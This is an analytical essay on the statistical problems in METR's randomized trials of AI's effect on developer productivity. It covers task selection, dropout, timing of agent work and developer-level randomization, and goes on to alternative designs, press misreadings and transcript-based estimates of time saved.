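Measuring the expected saving in minutes also makes the comparison partly one between long and short tasks. A ten-hour task that developers expect AI to shorten to nine hours counts as a large saving, even though it is only 10%, while a 50-minute task that they expect AI to shorten to five minutes does not. A percentage threshold would have been a better test of whether AI helps most where developers expect it to.

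TFD used a mixed-effects model to look for differences between developers. The model estimates each developer's usual speed and the effect AI has on them, but pulls these estimates towards the group average. This stops a few lucky tasks from making a developer look exceptional, though it can also hide one who is. The average cut in time was 7%, and the largest for any developer was 25%. The second trial had about 14 tasks per developer, slightly fewer than the first, so its individual estimates are unlikely to be precise. Becker made the same point to Latent Space about the first trial, when the hosts singled out Quentin Anthony's speedup.

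### What the released data can and cannot show

The dataset has the information TFD needed: each task's two forecasts, whether AI was allowed, how long the task took, and which tasks came from the same developer. Anyone can use it to check whether AI's measured effect was larger when developers expected more from it.

The data cannot show which tasks developers left out of the study, or how AI would have affected the productivity of people who declined to take part. If the dataset contained very few tasks on which a developer expected AI to save ten hours, such tasks might have been rare, or developers might have left them out to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. More sophisticated statistics could not distinguish between these explanations without outside information, such as a list of everything the developers worked on during those months.

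TFD nevertheless roughly estimates how much selection might matter by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing. It also assumes that the effect on the missing tasks is seven percentage points larger than average, matching the gap between 5% and 12%, and that the missing developers resemble the one with the largest speedup. Adjusting for tasks alone gives a cut in task time of about 10%, and adjusting for developers as well gives nearly 30%. TFD averages the two to get 20%, or a speed multiplier of 1.25x.

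TFD stresses that this calculation cannot correct for selection and is not a best guess. The assumption that half the tasks are missing is particularly doubtful, because METR had found that 30% to 50% of developers held back *some* tasks, which could be a much smaller share of all tasks. But the calculation also assumes that the missing work resembles the most favourable work in the dataset. If developers held back tasks that an agent could do in a tenth of the time, the data may include nothing similar enough to estimate the effect on them, and 20% could be far too low.

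## How selection distorted the second trial

METR attributes the trial's unreliability mainly to decisions developers made before random assignment. Some declined to join, and others joined but left some of their work out of the study. The evidence comes from surveys, interviews and developers' own comments.

### Developers who stayed out

METR found it harder to recruit and keep developers for the second trial. A growing share said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even though METR would pay them for tasks they had chosen themselves. One developer from the first trial was "torn" about METR's invitation to return because they wanted to help update the data but also really liked using AI.

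METR concludes that the trial is missing the developers who expect the most from AI. If they also gain the most from it, the trial's average understates AI's effect on developers in general. The most active adopters may also be the people METR most wants to learn about.

METR has not said how many people declined to take part, so it is impossible to calculate how much their absence affected the results. Six of the original 16 developers did not return, but METR does not attribute all six absences to AI.

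The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour is a rival explanation. METR believes the cut contributed, but that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. Some evidence from before the cut supports this view. After the first trial, which paid $150 an hour, one developer said they were unlikely to take part in another because they didn't want to give up AI on half their work. Ruben Bloom had also already held back some tasks. But pay and expectations both changed between the two trials, so comparing the trials cannot separate their effects.

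Lower pay probably made developers who rely on AI even less willing to take part. Suppose a task takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Doing it without AI takes 18 extra hours, for which METR would have paid $2,700 at the old rate and $900 at the new one. A developer who values their time at $100 an hour would accept the first offer and refuse the second. The trial therefore loses people for whom AI saves a lot of time, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

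But low pay also drives people away for reasons unrelated to AI, such as having better-paid work. If those people are mostly experts on their own code, their absence could make AI look more useful than it is, because the first trial suggested that AI helps least with work a developer already knows well. METR does not say which developers the pay cut deterred, so the cut's overall effect on the estimate is unclear.

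### Tasks that developers held back

Between 30% and 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One of the new developers avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed". Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

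The first of these developers had a good reason to hold such tasks back. Outside the trial, the task takes 2 hours with AI. Submitting it brings an even chance of having to work without AI and spend 20 hours instead, which adds nine hours on average. If AI only shortens a task from 2 hours to 1 hour 54 minutes, submitting it adds three minutes on average. Hourly pay makes up for some of this, but the more time AI saves on a task, the stronger the incentive to keep it out of a trial meant to measure those savings.

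The resulting bias has a simple formula. For each task, let τ be the natural logarithm of the ratio of the time it takes with AI to the time it takes without AI. τ is negative if AI saves time, and about −0.69 if AI halves the time. Let p be the chance that the developer submits the task, and let E be the average over all the tasks the developer might have submitted.

The average effect of AI on all of these tasks is E[τ]. But a task that developers are twice as likely to submit counts twice as much in the trial, so the trial estimates a weighted average, E[pτ]/E[p]. The bias is the difference between the two:

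bias = E[pτ]/E[p] − E[τ] = (E[pτ] − E[p]·E[τ])/E[p] = Cov(τ, p)/E[p]

Cov(τ, p), the covariance of τ and p, is positive if tasks with a high τ also tend to have a high p, and negative if they tend to have a low one. When developers hold back the tasks that AI shortens most, the tasks with the most negative τ have the lowest p, so the covariance is positive. The trial's estimate is then higher than the true average, and AI appears to save less time than it does. Collecting more tasks does not correct this if developers keep choosing them in the same way.

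Andrews and Oster (2019), in *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias*, derive the same expression for trials that people choose whether to join. A World Bank blog post describes an equivalent version by Olsen, Orr, Bell and Stuart, who multiply three quantities: how much the effect varies, how much the chance of inclusion varies relative to its average, and the correlation between the effect and the chance of inclusion. If any is zero, there is no bias. Developers could therefore hold back any number of tasks without biasing the result if AI helped equally with all tasks, or if they chose which ones to hold back at random.

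An invented example shows how large the bias can be. A developer has 100 tasks. Seventy of them take 2 hours each without AI and 1.9 hours with it. The other 30 take 6 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it. All 100 tasks would take 320 hours without AI and 193 with it, a 40% reduction. If the developer holds back half of the 30 longer tasks from the study, the remaining work takes 230 hours without AI and 163 with it, a 29% reduction. If the developer holds back all 30, the reduction is only 5%.

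| Longer tasks held back | Change in total time | Average change on the log scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | −40% | −31% |
| 15 of 30 | −29% | −21% |
| All 30 | −5% | −5% |

The last column converts the average τ back into a percentage, which is approximately what METR's equation estimates. It shows a smaller benefit in the first two rows because the logarithm gives every task equal weight, whereas long tasks contribute more to total time. With half of the longer tasks held back, Cov(τ, p) is about 0.11 and E[p] is 0.85, so the formula gives a bias of about 0.13, which is the difference between the average τ for all the tasks (−0.37) and for the submitted ones (−0.24).

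METR thinks that selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the size of the bias also depends on how much time AI would have saved on the missing tasks. Suppose that 40% of developers each held back a fifth of their tasks, so that 8% of all tasks are missing. Suppose also that AI cuts the time for the other 92% by an average of 6%, the pooled estimate from the second trial. If AI would have cut the time for the missing tasks by a third, the average reduction for all tasks, calculated on the log scale, is only about 9%. If AI would have cut it by 90%, as in the developer's example of a task that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it, the average reduction is about 21%.

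Researchers can sometimes correct for selection if they know enough about the people who stayed out. Andrews and Oster give the example of an experiment at a Chinese call centre. About half of the workers volunteered to try working from home, and the volunteers allowed to do so were chosen at random. The volunteers' commutes averaged 112 minutes, compared with 97 for the whole workforce, and they were more likely to have children. Adjusting for the recorded differences raised the estimated gain in job performance by about 7%. Andrews and Oster calculated that the bias from unrecorded differences would have to be more than ten times as large as this adjustment, and in the opposite direction, to wipe out the gain.

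To make the same kind of correction, METR would need to know how much the developers who declined to take part use AI, or how long developers expected the tasks they held back to take with and without AI. Even with that data, the method assumes that selection is fairly weak and that every kind of person or task sometimes enters the trial, but the tasks on which AI saves the most time may never enter it.

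### Tasks abandoned after assignment

A trial that is missing some tasks can still correctly measure AI's effect on the ones it includes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls this internal validity, meaning that the difference between the two conditions comes from AI. External validity is whether the result also holds for other people, tasks and settings. Developers damage external validity when they decline to join or hold tasks back, and internal validity when they abandon tasks because of the condition METR assigned.

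Some developers in the second trial were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI. One finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI.

Suppose each condition has three tasks that would take 2, 2 and 10 hours without AI, and that AI halves the time for every task. The AI-allowed tasks then take 1, 1 and 5 hours, an average of 2 hours 20 minutes. If developers finish all the AI-disallowed tasks, those tasks average 4 hours 40 minutes, and the trial correctly shows a 50% reduction. But if developers abandon the 10-hour task when they can't use AI, the remaining AI-disallowed tasks average only 2 hours. The AI-allowed tasks then appear to take 17% longer, even though AI halved the time for each one.

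METR's equation should be much more accurate than this comparison of averages, because it adjusts for how long developers forecast each task would take without AI. If they had correctly forecast 2, 2 and 10 hours, the equation would find the 50% reduction by comparing the 1-hour tasks with the 2-hour ones.

The adjustment fails if developers abandon tasks that prove much harder than they forecast, which was the most common reason for deliberately dropping a task in the first trial. If a developer gives up on such a task without AI but would have finished it with AI, the trial loses an unexpectedly long AI-disallowed task and keeps similar AI-allowed ones. This lowers the average time of the remaining AI-disallowed tasks relative to their forecasts, so AI seems less useful than it is.

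The developer who finished no AI-disallowed tasks causes a different problem, because their AI-allowed tasks can't be compared with AI-disallowed tasks of their own. In the first trial, Becker and colleagues generally did not give each developer a separate baseline, because they found that it explained little once they accounted for the forecasts. An equation without these baselines compares this developer's AI-allowed tasks with other people's AI-disallowed tasks. AI then looks worse than it is if the developer tends to take longer than they forecast, and better if they tend to finish sooner.

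Excluding developers who abandoned tasks is not a very reliable solution, especially in a small trial. In the first trial, Becker and colleagues found a 42% slowdown after excluding the three developers with unfinished AI-disallowed tasks, but a 21% slowdown after excluding everyone with any unfinished tasks. A difference this large is probably due more to the small number of developers than to the tasks they abandoned.

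METR considered dropout in the second trial a less severe problem than people declining to join or holding tasks back. It has not said how many tasks developers abandoned in each condition, which would be the most useful number for checking that judgment.

### Timing work that an agent does

Even for completed tasks, the recorded times may not be comparable between the two conditions. A developer who writes code by hand can usually say roughly how long it took, but one who uses a coding agent may do unrelated work while the agent runs, returning now and then to answer its questions. Some developers told METR they found it hard to say how much time they had spent on such tasks.

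Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, leaves an agent to work for 50 minutes, and spends 15 minutes checking the result. The task would have taken an hour without AI. If the developer reports only the 25 minutes of active work, AI has cut the time by 58%. If they report all 75 minutes, AI seems to have made the task take 25% longer.

If the developer did other useful work while waiting, 25 minutes is the better answer for measuring productivity, and including the wait makes AI look less useful than it is. But developers may also forget short interruptions to check on the agent or remember what they had asked it to do, which would overstate AI's usefulness. METR does not say which mistake was more common, so the direction of the overall error is unclear.

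Running agents in parallel can also affect the times for AI-disallowed tasks. If a developer does one of these by hand while an agent works on an AI-allowed task in another window, interruptions from the agent can make the manual task take longer, and the trial counts the delay as a benefit of AI. This is a version of Recht's objection to the first trial, that work on one task can affect how long another takes. Screen recordings are also a less useful check on reported times when a developer switches between several tasks.

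In its announcement, METR listed the timing problem among those it judged less severe than selection. But in its progress report for December 2025 to February 2026, METR gave it as one of two reasons why the trial's method is now unreliable, and referred to "many developers" working on several tasks at once. The problem will probably get worse as agents work for longer without help, because developers will spend more of the time between a task's start and end on something else.

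### Different work in the two conditions

Some developers told METR that having access to AI changed the quality of their code and how much documentation and how many tests they wrote. METR does not say whether the work was better with AI or without it. The completion times understate AI's benefit if developers used it to write tests they would otherwise have skipped, but overstate it if they accepted worse code to finish sooner, since someone may have to spend the saved time on repairs later.

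Both are plausible. In the first trial, one developer said that without AI they would probably have put less effort into getting a project's Python tools exactly right. Another used AI to make tedious changes that might not have been worth making by hand.

Agents also changed which tasks developers attempted. Some developers told METR that they had started choosing work that suited AI. If they did more of this work outside the trial than inside it, the trial understates AI's effect on their usual work. But if they submitted many such tasks to the trial, it may overstate how much AI helps with the work they would have done anyway.

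Saving time on a task is also worth less if the developer would never have done it without AI. If a feature takes 2 hours with an agent and 20 hours by hand, a developer who would not have spent 20 hours on it gains the feature for 2 hours of work but does not save 18 hours. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, applied the same reasoning to its own 2026 analysis of contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository. It treated its estimates of how long their work would have taken without AI as only an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built different things. When AI changes which tasks developers attempt, the time saved can therefore be larger than the gain in the value of their work, even if every recorded time is correct.

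### Knowing which condition you are in

Developers in both of METR's trials necessarily knew whether they were allowed to use AI. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience running trials of AI's effect on human performance, who described this as a general limitation. Participants' expectations can affect how they work, so the measured effect partly reflects what they believe about AI.

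In METR's second trial, developers who disliked working without AI might have put less effort into the AI-disallowed tasks or taken more breaks from them. Completion time includes only active work, so breaks would not affect it, but slower work on these tasks would make AI look more useful than it is. METR does not report seeing reduced effort, but it seems plausible because some developers described working without AI as painful.

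Cheating would have the opposite effect. If AI saves time and some developers secretly use it on AI-disallowed tasks, the two conditions become more alike and the measured benefit shrinks. One of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected cheating to be a bigger problem in these trials than in drug trials, where people in the control group usually can't get the drug. Cheating was rare in METR's first trial, but the temptation was presumably stronger by late 2025, because developers had better agents and were less used to working without them.

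### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR thinks selection probably made its estimate a lower bound on how much time AI saved the developers in the trial. That means it takes the covariance in the formula to be positive. METR bases this on the survey, from which it infers that developers held back tasks on which they *expected* AI to help a lot. But the estimate is too low only if AI *actually* saves more time on those tasks than on the ones they submitted.

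This inference doesn't require developers to be right about AI's average benefit. In the first trial, they expected AI to save them time, and it slowed them down. But if they overestimate the benefit by the same amount on every task, they still rank the tasks correctly, and the covariance has the same sign.

Suppose the developer who expected AI to cut a task from 20 hours to 2 was wrong, and it would have taken 12 hours with AI. That is still a 40% reduction. If the true average reduction for the submitted tasks is 6%, leaving this one out makes AI look less useful than it is. Leaving it out would make AI look more useful than it is only if the task would have taken more than about 19 hours with AI.

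METR's argument depends on developers being good at judging where AI helps more, and the first trial provides some evidence that they are. In that trial, AI caused no slowdown on roughly the third of tasks where developers forecast the largest time savings. If developers had held back those tasks, and AI's effect on them was exactly zero, the measured slowdown would have been about 30% instead of 19%. TFD's reanalysis of the second trial also found a larger benefit where developers expected to save more time, though the evidence for a difference was very weak.

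Neither result is conclusive, and each third of the first trial has only about 80 tasks. The correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times shows that developers know which tasks are long, but they could know that without knowing which ones AI will shorten.

The tasks developers held back may also differ from anything in the data. Developers' most extreme forecasts are likely to include many of their biggest mistakes, so tasks they expect AI to finish in a tenth of the time will probably take longer than that. This is a good reason not to take the forecasts literally when estimating the size of the bias, but a weaker objection to METR's claim about its direction, which only requires the real savings on these tasks to be larger than average.

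A more serious possibility is that developers held tasks back because AI made them less unpleasant rather than much faster. METR's survey found that developers did not want to do certain tasks without AI, which fits either reason. The developer who mentioned 2 hours and 20 hours was clearly thinking about time. But the one who preferred an Uber to walking also said "my head's going to explode" from doing too much the old-fashioned way, which sounds at least partly like a complaint about effort. Some developers in the first trial found that working with AI took less effort, even though AI slowed the group down on average. If developers mostly held back tedious tasks on which AI saved little time, the covariance could be zero or negative, and the estimate would not be a lower bound.

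Extending the claim to developers who declined to join assumes that people who are more enthusiastic about AI also gain more from it. The first trial gives little support for this. AI slowed developers who had already used Cursor, GitHub Copilot or web chatbots about as much as those who had not. Experience may matter more with agents than it did with those earlier tools, particularly if experienced users run several at once. Heavy users may also have become slower at working without AI, as Nate Rush suggested after the first trial, which would inflate AI's measured effect on them.

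For the measured benefit to be too small, the selection effects must also outweigh any errors in the opposite direction. It could be too large if developers forgot time they spent supervising agents, worked half-heartedly without AI, or accepted worse code with AI. METR judged the problems with timing and quality less severe than selection. That seems reasonable if developers held back many tasks on which AI would save something like 18 hours out of 20, but METR has not published estimates of the size of any of these errors.

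Finally, a trial that understates AI's benefit on average can still overstate it by chance. This is a bigger concern for the ten returning developers, whose estimated 18% reduction in task time has a wide confidence interval, than for the 47 new ones, whose estimated reduction was only 4% and somewhat more precise. AI quite plausibly saved the new developers more than 4% of their time on the work they might have submitted, but there is much less reason to treat 18% as a minimum for the returning developers.

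## The February 2026 announcement and the designs proposed instead

In METR's announcement of 24 February 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. They called the second trial's data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase, and thought the trial's central estimate was probably a bad proxy for AI's real effect on participants.

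METR's claim that AI helped more than before is modest. Its estimate for early 2025 was a slowdown, so the claim would be true even if AI had merely stopped slowing developers down. METR based the claim on conversations with participants, although the first trial had shown how wrong developers can be about their own speed, and METR warns that the very high speedups some of them report may be unreliable. A comparison over time is easier to defend than an estimate of the speedup itself, because a developer who overrates AI by the same amount in both years still gets the change right. The raw estimates also moved in the same direction. But the claim is still an informed judgment rather than a measurement, because METR does not say how it allowed for developers' optimism.

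More data of the same kind would not have helped much because METR expected selection to get worse as models improve. Becker told Latent Space that repeating the design seemed "tricky", but mentioned having some ideas for new ones. The announcement lists six lines of research, three of which would still require some people to work without AI: shorter, more intensive experiments; fixed-task experiments; and trials that randomize developers. The other three are observational data, questionnaires and evaluations of agents working alone.

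### Paying people to work without AI

METR suggests that shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, would get more developers to comply. It gives no further details, but developers would probably find it easier to give up AI on half their work for a week than for months. Researchers could also ask them to include every task they work on that week, and observe them closely enough to time work with agents accurately.

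Developers could still postpone the tasks they most want AI for until the week without AI is over, and a week is too short for large projects. Someone who has relied on agents for a year may also need several days to get used to writing code by hand again. In a short trial, the slowdown during that adjustment would look like a benefit of AI.

Higher pay reduces the incentive to hold tasks back. Suppose a task would take a developer *a* hours with AI and *b* hours without it, and the developer values an hour at *v* dollars. Outside the trial, the task takes *a* hours. Inside it, the task has an even chance of taking *a* or *b* hours, so it takes (b − a)/2 extra hours on average, and METR pays *w* dollars for every hour worked. Submitting the task is worthwhile if

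w·(a + b)/2 ≥ v·(b − a)/2

Writing r for b/a, the speed multiplier on that task, this becomes

w ≥ v·(r − 1)/(r + 1)

For a developer who values an hour at $100, a rate of $33 an hour is enough if AI doubles their speed, $50 if it triples it, and $82 if it makes them ten times as fast. On these assumptions, the second trial, which paid $50, would have lost every task on which AI more than tripled this developer's speed, while the first, which paid $150, would have lost none. For a developer who values an hour at $200, even $150 is too little if AI makes them more than seven times as fast.

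The hourly rate needed never rises above *v*, but the total cost keeps growing because the hours do. For a task that takes two hours with AI, the smallest sufficient payment averages $100 if AI doubles the developer's speed and $900 if it makes them ten times as fast. In a report on a survey it ran from February to April 2026, METR also said that trials might become more expensive as doing tasks without AI takes more effort. Any dislike of working by hand, which the formula ignores, would raise the payment further.

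The median respondent to that survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because a Claude model had estimated the salaries. It still illustrates a limit on what pay can do, because an offer just large enough for the median person leaves out the half who value AI more. METR would have to pay well above the median price to recruit the keenest users.

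### Setting the task

In a fixed-task experiment, the researchers choose the work, so developers cannot hold back tasks that suit AI. METR describes this as reverting to a simpler design, since its first trial was novel in letting developers choose their own tasks.

Developers can still refuse to take part, or quit once they learn they must work without AI. The code is also new to everyone. The first trial suggested that AI helps least with familiar code, and if so, a fixed task will tend to show a larger benefit than experts get on their own projects. The result may depend heavily on which task the researchers pick.

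A fixed task, unlike the issues in METR's earlier trials, is usually of no use to the people doing it, so their pay has to cover all of their time. Someone also has to design and test the task.

In METR's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (2026), Luca Righetti describes what a large trial with set tasks can involve. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or only the internet, and they attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. A programming experiment needs no laboratory and could be much cheaper, but Righetti thought finding capable staff was a bigger obstacle than money. AI companies also released four new frontier models during the trial, so the results were soon out of date.

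According to Righetti, most of the costs of such a trial are fixed, and adding another AI model for participants to use is straightforward. A trial can therefore compare two models and drop the group that has no AI. METR eventually tried this in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot that randomly assigned each participant an older or a newer model. This design avoids the refusals, but it measures the gain from a better model, not the gain from having AI at all.

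### Randomizing developers

Developer-level randomization assigns each participant to use AI for all of their tasks or for none. This prevents one kind of interference between tasks, because nobody has an agent running on an AI-allowed task while doing an AI-disallowed one by hand.

METR expects the design to reduce some of the problems with task selection. The size of the reduction depends on how researchers collect the tasks. If they count everything a developer does during the study, developers can't withhold tasks. If developers submit a list before they learn their condition, they may leave out the same tasks as before, because they could still have to do the whole list without AI. If they submit it afterwards, those with AI may choose different work from those without, which would make the two groups no longer comparable.

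METR warns that the design makes the sample of developers more skewed. Volunteers face an even chance of losing AI completely, which a heavy user may find much harder to accept than losing it for half of their tasks. Those who lose it may also ask for it back before the study ends, as Microsoft's control group did with Copilot.

Time per task is also a poor measure if the group with AI takes on different work. Becker told Latent Space that an ideal version would randomize whole companies and compare their profits or valuations. That would come much closer to measuring the value of the work. But few companies would agree to take part, and the trial would need a great many because profits depend on so much besides AI.

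### Why randomizing developers gives a less precise answer

METR also notes that developer-level randomization has less statistical power, so it is less likely to detect a real effect. The second trial, for example, had 57 developers and roughly 800 tasks, so randomizing by developer would leave far fewer units to compare than randomizing by task.

Some developers habitually take longer than they forecast, and others finish early. If every developer works both with and without AI, a slow developer raises both averages, and the gap between the averages barely changes. If each developer works in only one condition, chance may put more of the slow developers in the group with AI. This makes AI look worse than it is, and collecting more tasks from the same people does not correct it.

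The loss of precision depends on how much of the variation in completion times, after adjusting for the forecasts, comes from differences between developers. Call this share ρ. If developers do m tasks each, for a total of N, then randomizing developers gives about as much information as randomizing this many unrelated tasks:

effective number of tasks = N / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here N is 800 and m is about 14. If ρ is 0, developers do not differ from one another, and all 800 tasks count as independent observations. If ρ is 1, all of a developer's tasks run over or under by the same proportion, so each developer's tasks after the first add no information, and there are effectively only 57 observations.

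| Share of variation that lies between developers (ρ) | Effective number of tasks | Width of the confidence interval, compared with randomizing tasks | Developers needed to match the precision of randomizing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 347 | 1.6 times as wide | 146 |
| 0.3 | 163 | 2.6 times as wide | 400 |
| 0.5 | 106 | 3.9 times as wide | 857 |

Randomizing developers instead of tasks widens the intervals by more than the effective number of tasks alone would imply, because randomizing tasks also removes the differences between developers from the error. The ratio of the variance when randomizing developers to the variance when randomizing tasks is (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)/(1 − ρ), and the ratio of the interval widths is its square root.

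The second trial's interval for all developers combined ran from roughly −16% to +5%. If METR had randomized developers instead, the interval would have run from about −21% to +12% with a ρ of 0.1. With a ρ of 0.3, it would have been about −30% to +26%, which is almost useless for deciding whether AI helps.

METR has not published a value of ρ for these tasks. It may be fairly low, since differences between developers explained little in the first trial once the analysis accounted for their forecasts. But even a ρ of 0.1 would mean finding about 90 more developers, and METR changed the design because developers had become hard to recruit. Asking the same developers for more tasks has limited value, because with a ρ of 0.3, 57 developers could never provide more information than 190 unrelated tasks.

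These calculations assume that AI changes everyone's speed by the same proportion. If its effect varies a lot and METR wants the average for developers in general, randomizing tasks also requires many developers, and its advantage is smaller.

### Methods that let everyone keep AI

Observational data avoid both refusals and held-back tasks because developers work as usual. METR mentions sources ranging from aggregate statistics, such as its figure that Claude Code writes about 4% of GitHub commits, to detailed transcripts of work with agents. It also planned to keep observing its pool of open-source developers.

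Neither kind of record shows how long the work would have taken without AI. The share of commits measures how much people use an agent, not how much faster it makes them. A transcript contains the developer's requests and the agent's actions, but someone still has to estimate how long a person would have needed. A week before the announcement, METR had published an attempt at this by Amy Deng, who used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its own technical staff.

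Because companies adopt AI at different times, economists can compare firms that have adopted it with firms that have not yet done so. Chen and Stratton (2026) did this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using records from 718 firms. The method assumes that, without AI, the adopters would have followed the same trend as the firms that had not yet adopted it, and it becomes harder to use once almost every firm has adopted AI. Observational data are relatively cheap to collect, but private companies often own the best records. Chen and Stratton needed an agreement with the engineering analytics company Jellyfish to use its records.

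Questionnaires can cover work that developers would never submit to a trial, and the value of what they produced as well as the time it took. But respondents have to do the hardest part of the measurement, imagining the same work without AI, and developers in the first trial got this badly wrong. METR was still optimistic that careful questions, combined with studies of how people spend their time, could produce useful signals.

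People can also decline to answer a questionnaire. In METR's survey that spring, only about 2% of the people it contacted by email responded, a far lower rate than among its staff and their acquaintances. But surveys are cheap. METR paid about 70% of the 349 respondents an average of $200 each, or roughly $50,000 in total. Surveying the same people again could show how their estimates change, which may be more informative than the estimates themselves if their optimism stays about the same.

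Evaluations of autonomous agents don't require developers to work without AI during the test, and each new model can easily be run on the same tasks. Much of METR's work of this kind estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model can complete half of the time. By early 2026, the best models were close to solving so many of the tasks in METR's expanded set that the set could not be used to measure stronger models, so METR needed to build longer tasks.

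Building benchmarks is expensive too. Righetti estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million, comparable to the biology trial's $1.9 million. AI models also seem to beat most such benchmarks within months, according to METR's article.

An agent's score is also a fairly indirect measure of how much it helps a person. Becker told Latent Space that METR's tasks have to be possible for a skilled person with little background knowledge, and that automatic grading makes them easier to run at scale. Both requirements exclude a lot of real work, including work that depends on years of familiarity with a project. An agent may fail half the tasks in an evaluation and still save a developer a lot of time, or pass them and leave a maintainer with hours of cleanup. Evaluations are better suited to METR's question of when AI could do research by itself than to measuring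 how much it speeds people up now.

### How people read the announcement

METR's −18% estimate covers only the ten returning developers, and its interval includes zero, so it is not a reliable measurement. The true benefit could still be larger than 18%. Some readers took the figure as proof that AI now made developers 18% more productive. Rob Bowley, who blogs about software development, wrote *METR's developer productivity research* to correct posts that made this claim, and he was right that METR had not concluded this.

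The blog Birchtree made a subtler version of the same mistake. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's warning about very weak evidence, then describes the early findings as indicating a "pretty significant" gain. The post supports this by contrasting the first trial's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Better tools are a good reason to expect a larger benefit, but much of the second trial's data predates the release of Opus 4.5.

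The announcement described problems with METR's second trial and did not withdraw the result of the first, but other readers treated it as proof that the earlier findings were void. *METR's Shocking Discovery* (2026), a blog post from March, claimed in its headline that studies of AI and productivity had been "systematically wrong". Becker told Latent Space that developers in the first trial had given METR basically all of their issues. His claim is slightly too strong, since Ruben Bloom had held some tasks back, but a few missing tasks do not invalidate a result about the remaining tasks.

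Becker continued to present the 19% slowdown after the announcement. The abstract of *Reconciling Impressive AI Benchmark Performance with Limited Developer Productivity Impacts* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), a talk on 16 March, contrasts the slowdown with agents that complete multi-hour benchmark tasks about half the time.

The original slowdown result is still not evidence about current tools. In April, the same blog that had called the earlier studies wrong published *METR's February 2026 Update* (2026), which claimed METR had confirmed that developers were "still 19% slower". METR had said nearly the opposite, that AI was probably helping more than before. Philipp Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, updated in October 2026, was more accurate. Dubach considered the original result valid for experienced developers working on familiar code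 in early 2025, but not a general conclusion about experienced developers today.

A third group of readers saw the announcement as a sign that developers depended on AI. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) reported that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to take part without AI. Bowley likewise wrote that developers relied on AI so much that they would not work without it. Both overstate what happened, because 57 developers did take part, and METR thought its lower pay had probably contributed to the refusals.

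Developers may refuse to work without AI because they expect it to save them a lot of time, which is mainly how METR explained the increase in selection. Refusal therefore doesn't necessarily show dependence, in the sense of being less able to work without AI. If developers' skills had declined, AI-disallowed tasks should have taken longer than similar tasks did in the first trial, but METR reports no such comparison.

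The Next Web suggested that AI might be making developers worse, because faster coding can leave more bugs to fix later. Its evidence came from sources other than METR, including two companies that sell tools for reviewing AI-written code, a conflict of interest the article acknowledges. METR's announcement includes no measurements of bugs or maintenance costs.

Bowley also doubted that anyone could practically run a good controlled experiment now that everyone uses AI. This is too pessimistic about experiments that compare one model with another, but it fairly describes the trouble METR expected if it kept asking developers to work without AI.

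## Transcripts and surveys, February to July 2026

Between February and July 2026, METR published three estimates of AI's benefit that did not require anyone to work without it. For one, METR had a language model estimate from transcripts what people would have achieved without AI. For another, it asked workers in a survey, and for the third, it inferred the answer from how much code Anthropic's employees were producing.

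### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Claude Code keeps a record of each session, including the user's messages and the agent's actions. In a note for METR (2026), Amy Deng analysed 5,305 of these transcripts, which seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January 2026. For each person and each day, Deng calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

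Deng estimated the time spent with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message to an agent. Each window counted once, even if the person was using several agents. Nobody had to remember how long they had spent supervising agents, which some developers in METR's second trial had found hard. But the method is crude, because a message that takes 30 seconds to type counts as ten minutes, while half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing counts as zero.

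GPT-4o first summarized what the agent had done, keeping the code changes in full. GPT-5 then identified which of the user's requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to get the same results without AI. Deng instructed GPT-5 to give no credit for failed or abandoned work, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs that the agent itself had introduced.

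Deng checked GPT-5's estimates against 34 human ones, most of them made by staff members about their own transcripts. On average, the model was within a factor of two or three of the human figure. That is accurate enough to tell a 10x saving from a 100x one, but not a 3x saving from a 5x one. The human estimates were guesses about work that nobody had done by hand, so close agreement would not prove that either was right.

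| Staff member | Time savings factor | Average number of main agents running at once | Hours using Claude Code per active day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6x | 2.3 | 11.3 |
| B | 6.3x | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| C | 5.1x | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| D | 3.9x | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| E | 3.3x | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| F | 3.2x | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| G | 2.1x | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The factors ranged from about 1.5x to about 13x, allowing for day-to-day variation. Staff member A often had more than ten terminal sessions open and wrote detailed plans so that some agents could work alone for hours. Deng suspects that running agents in parallel increases the saving, though seven people are too few to establish this. If so, a trial that makes developers do one issue at a time would understate what AI can do.

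A's figures are hard to take literally. A time saving factor of 11.6 over 11.3 hours a day amounts to about 130 hours of an experienced engineer's work every day, or more than three normal working weeks. In the most extreme session, A used two messages to have an agent evaluate 23 software tools against a specification, a task GPT-5 estimated would have taken a person 13 hours. Somebody working by hand would probably have tried only a few of the tools.

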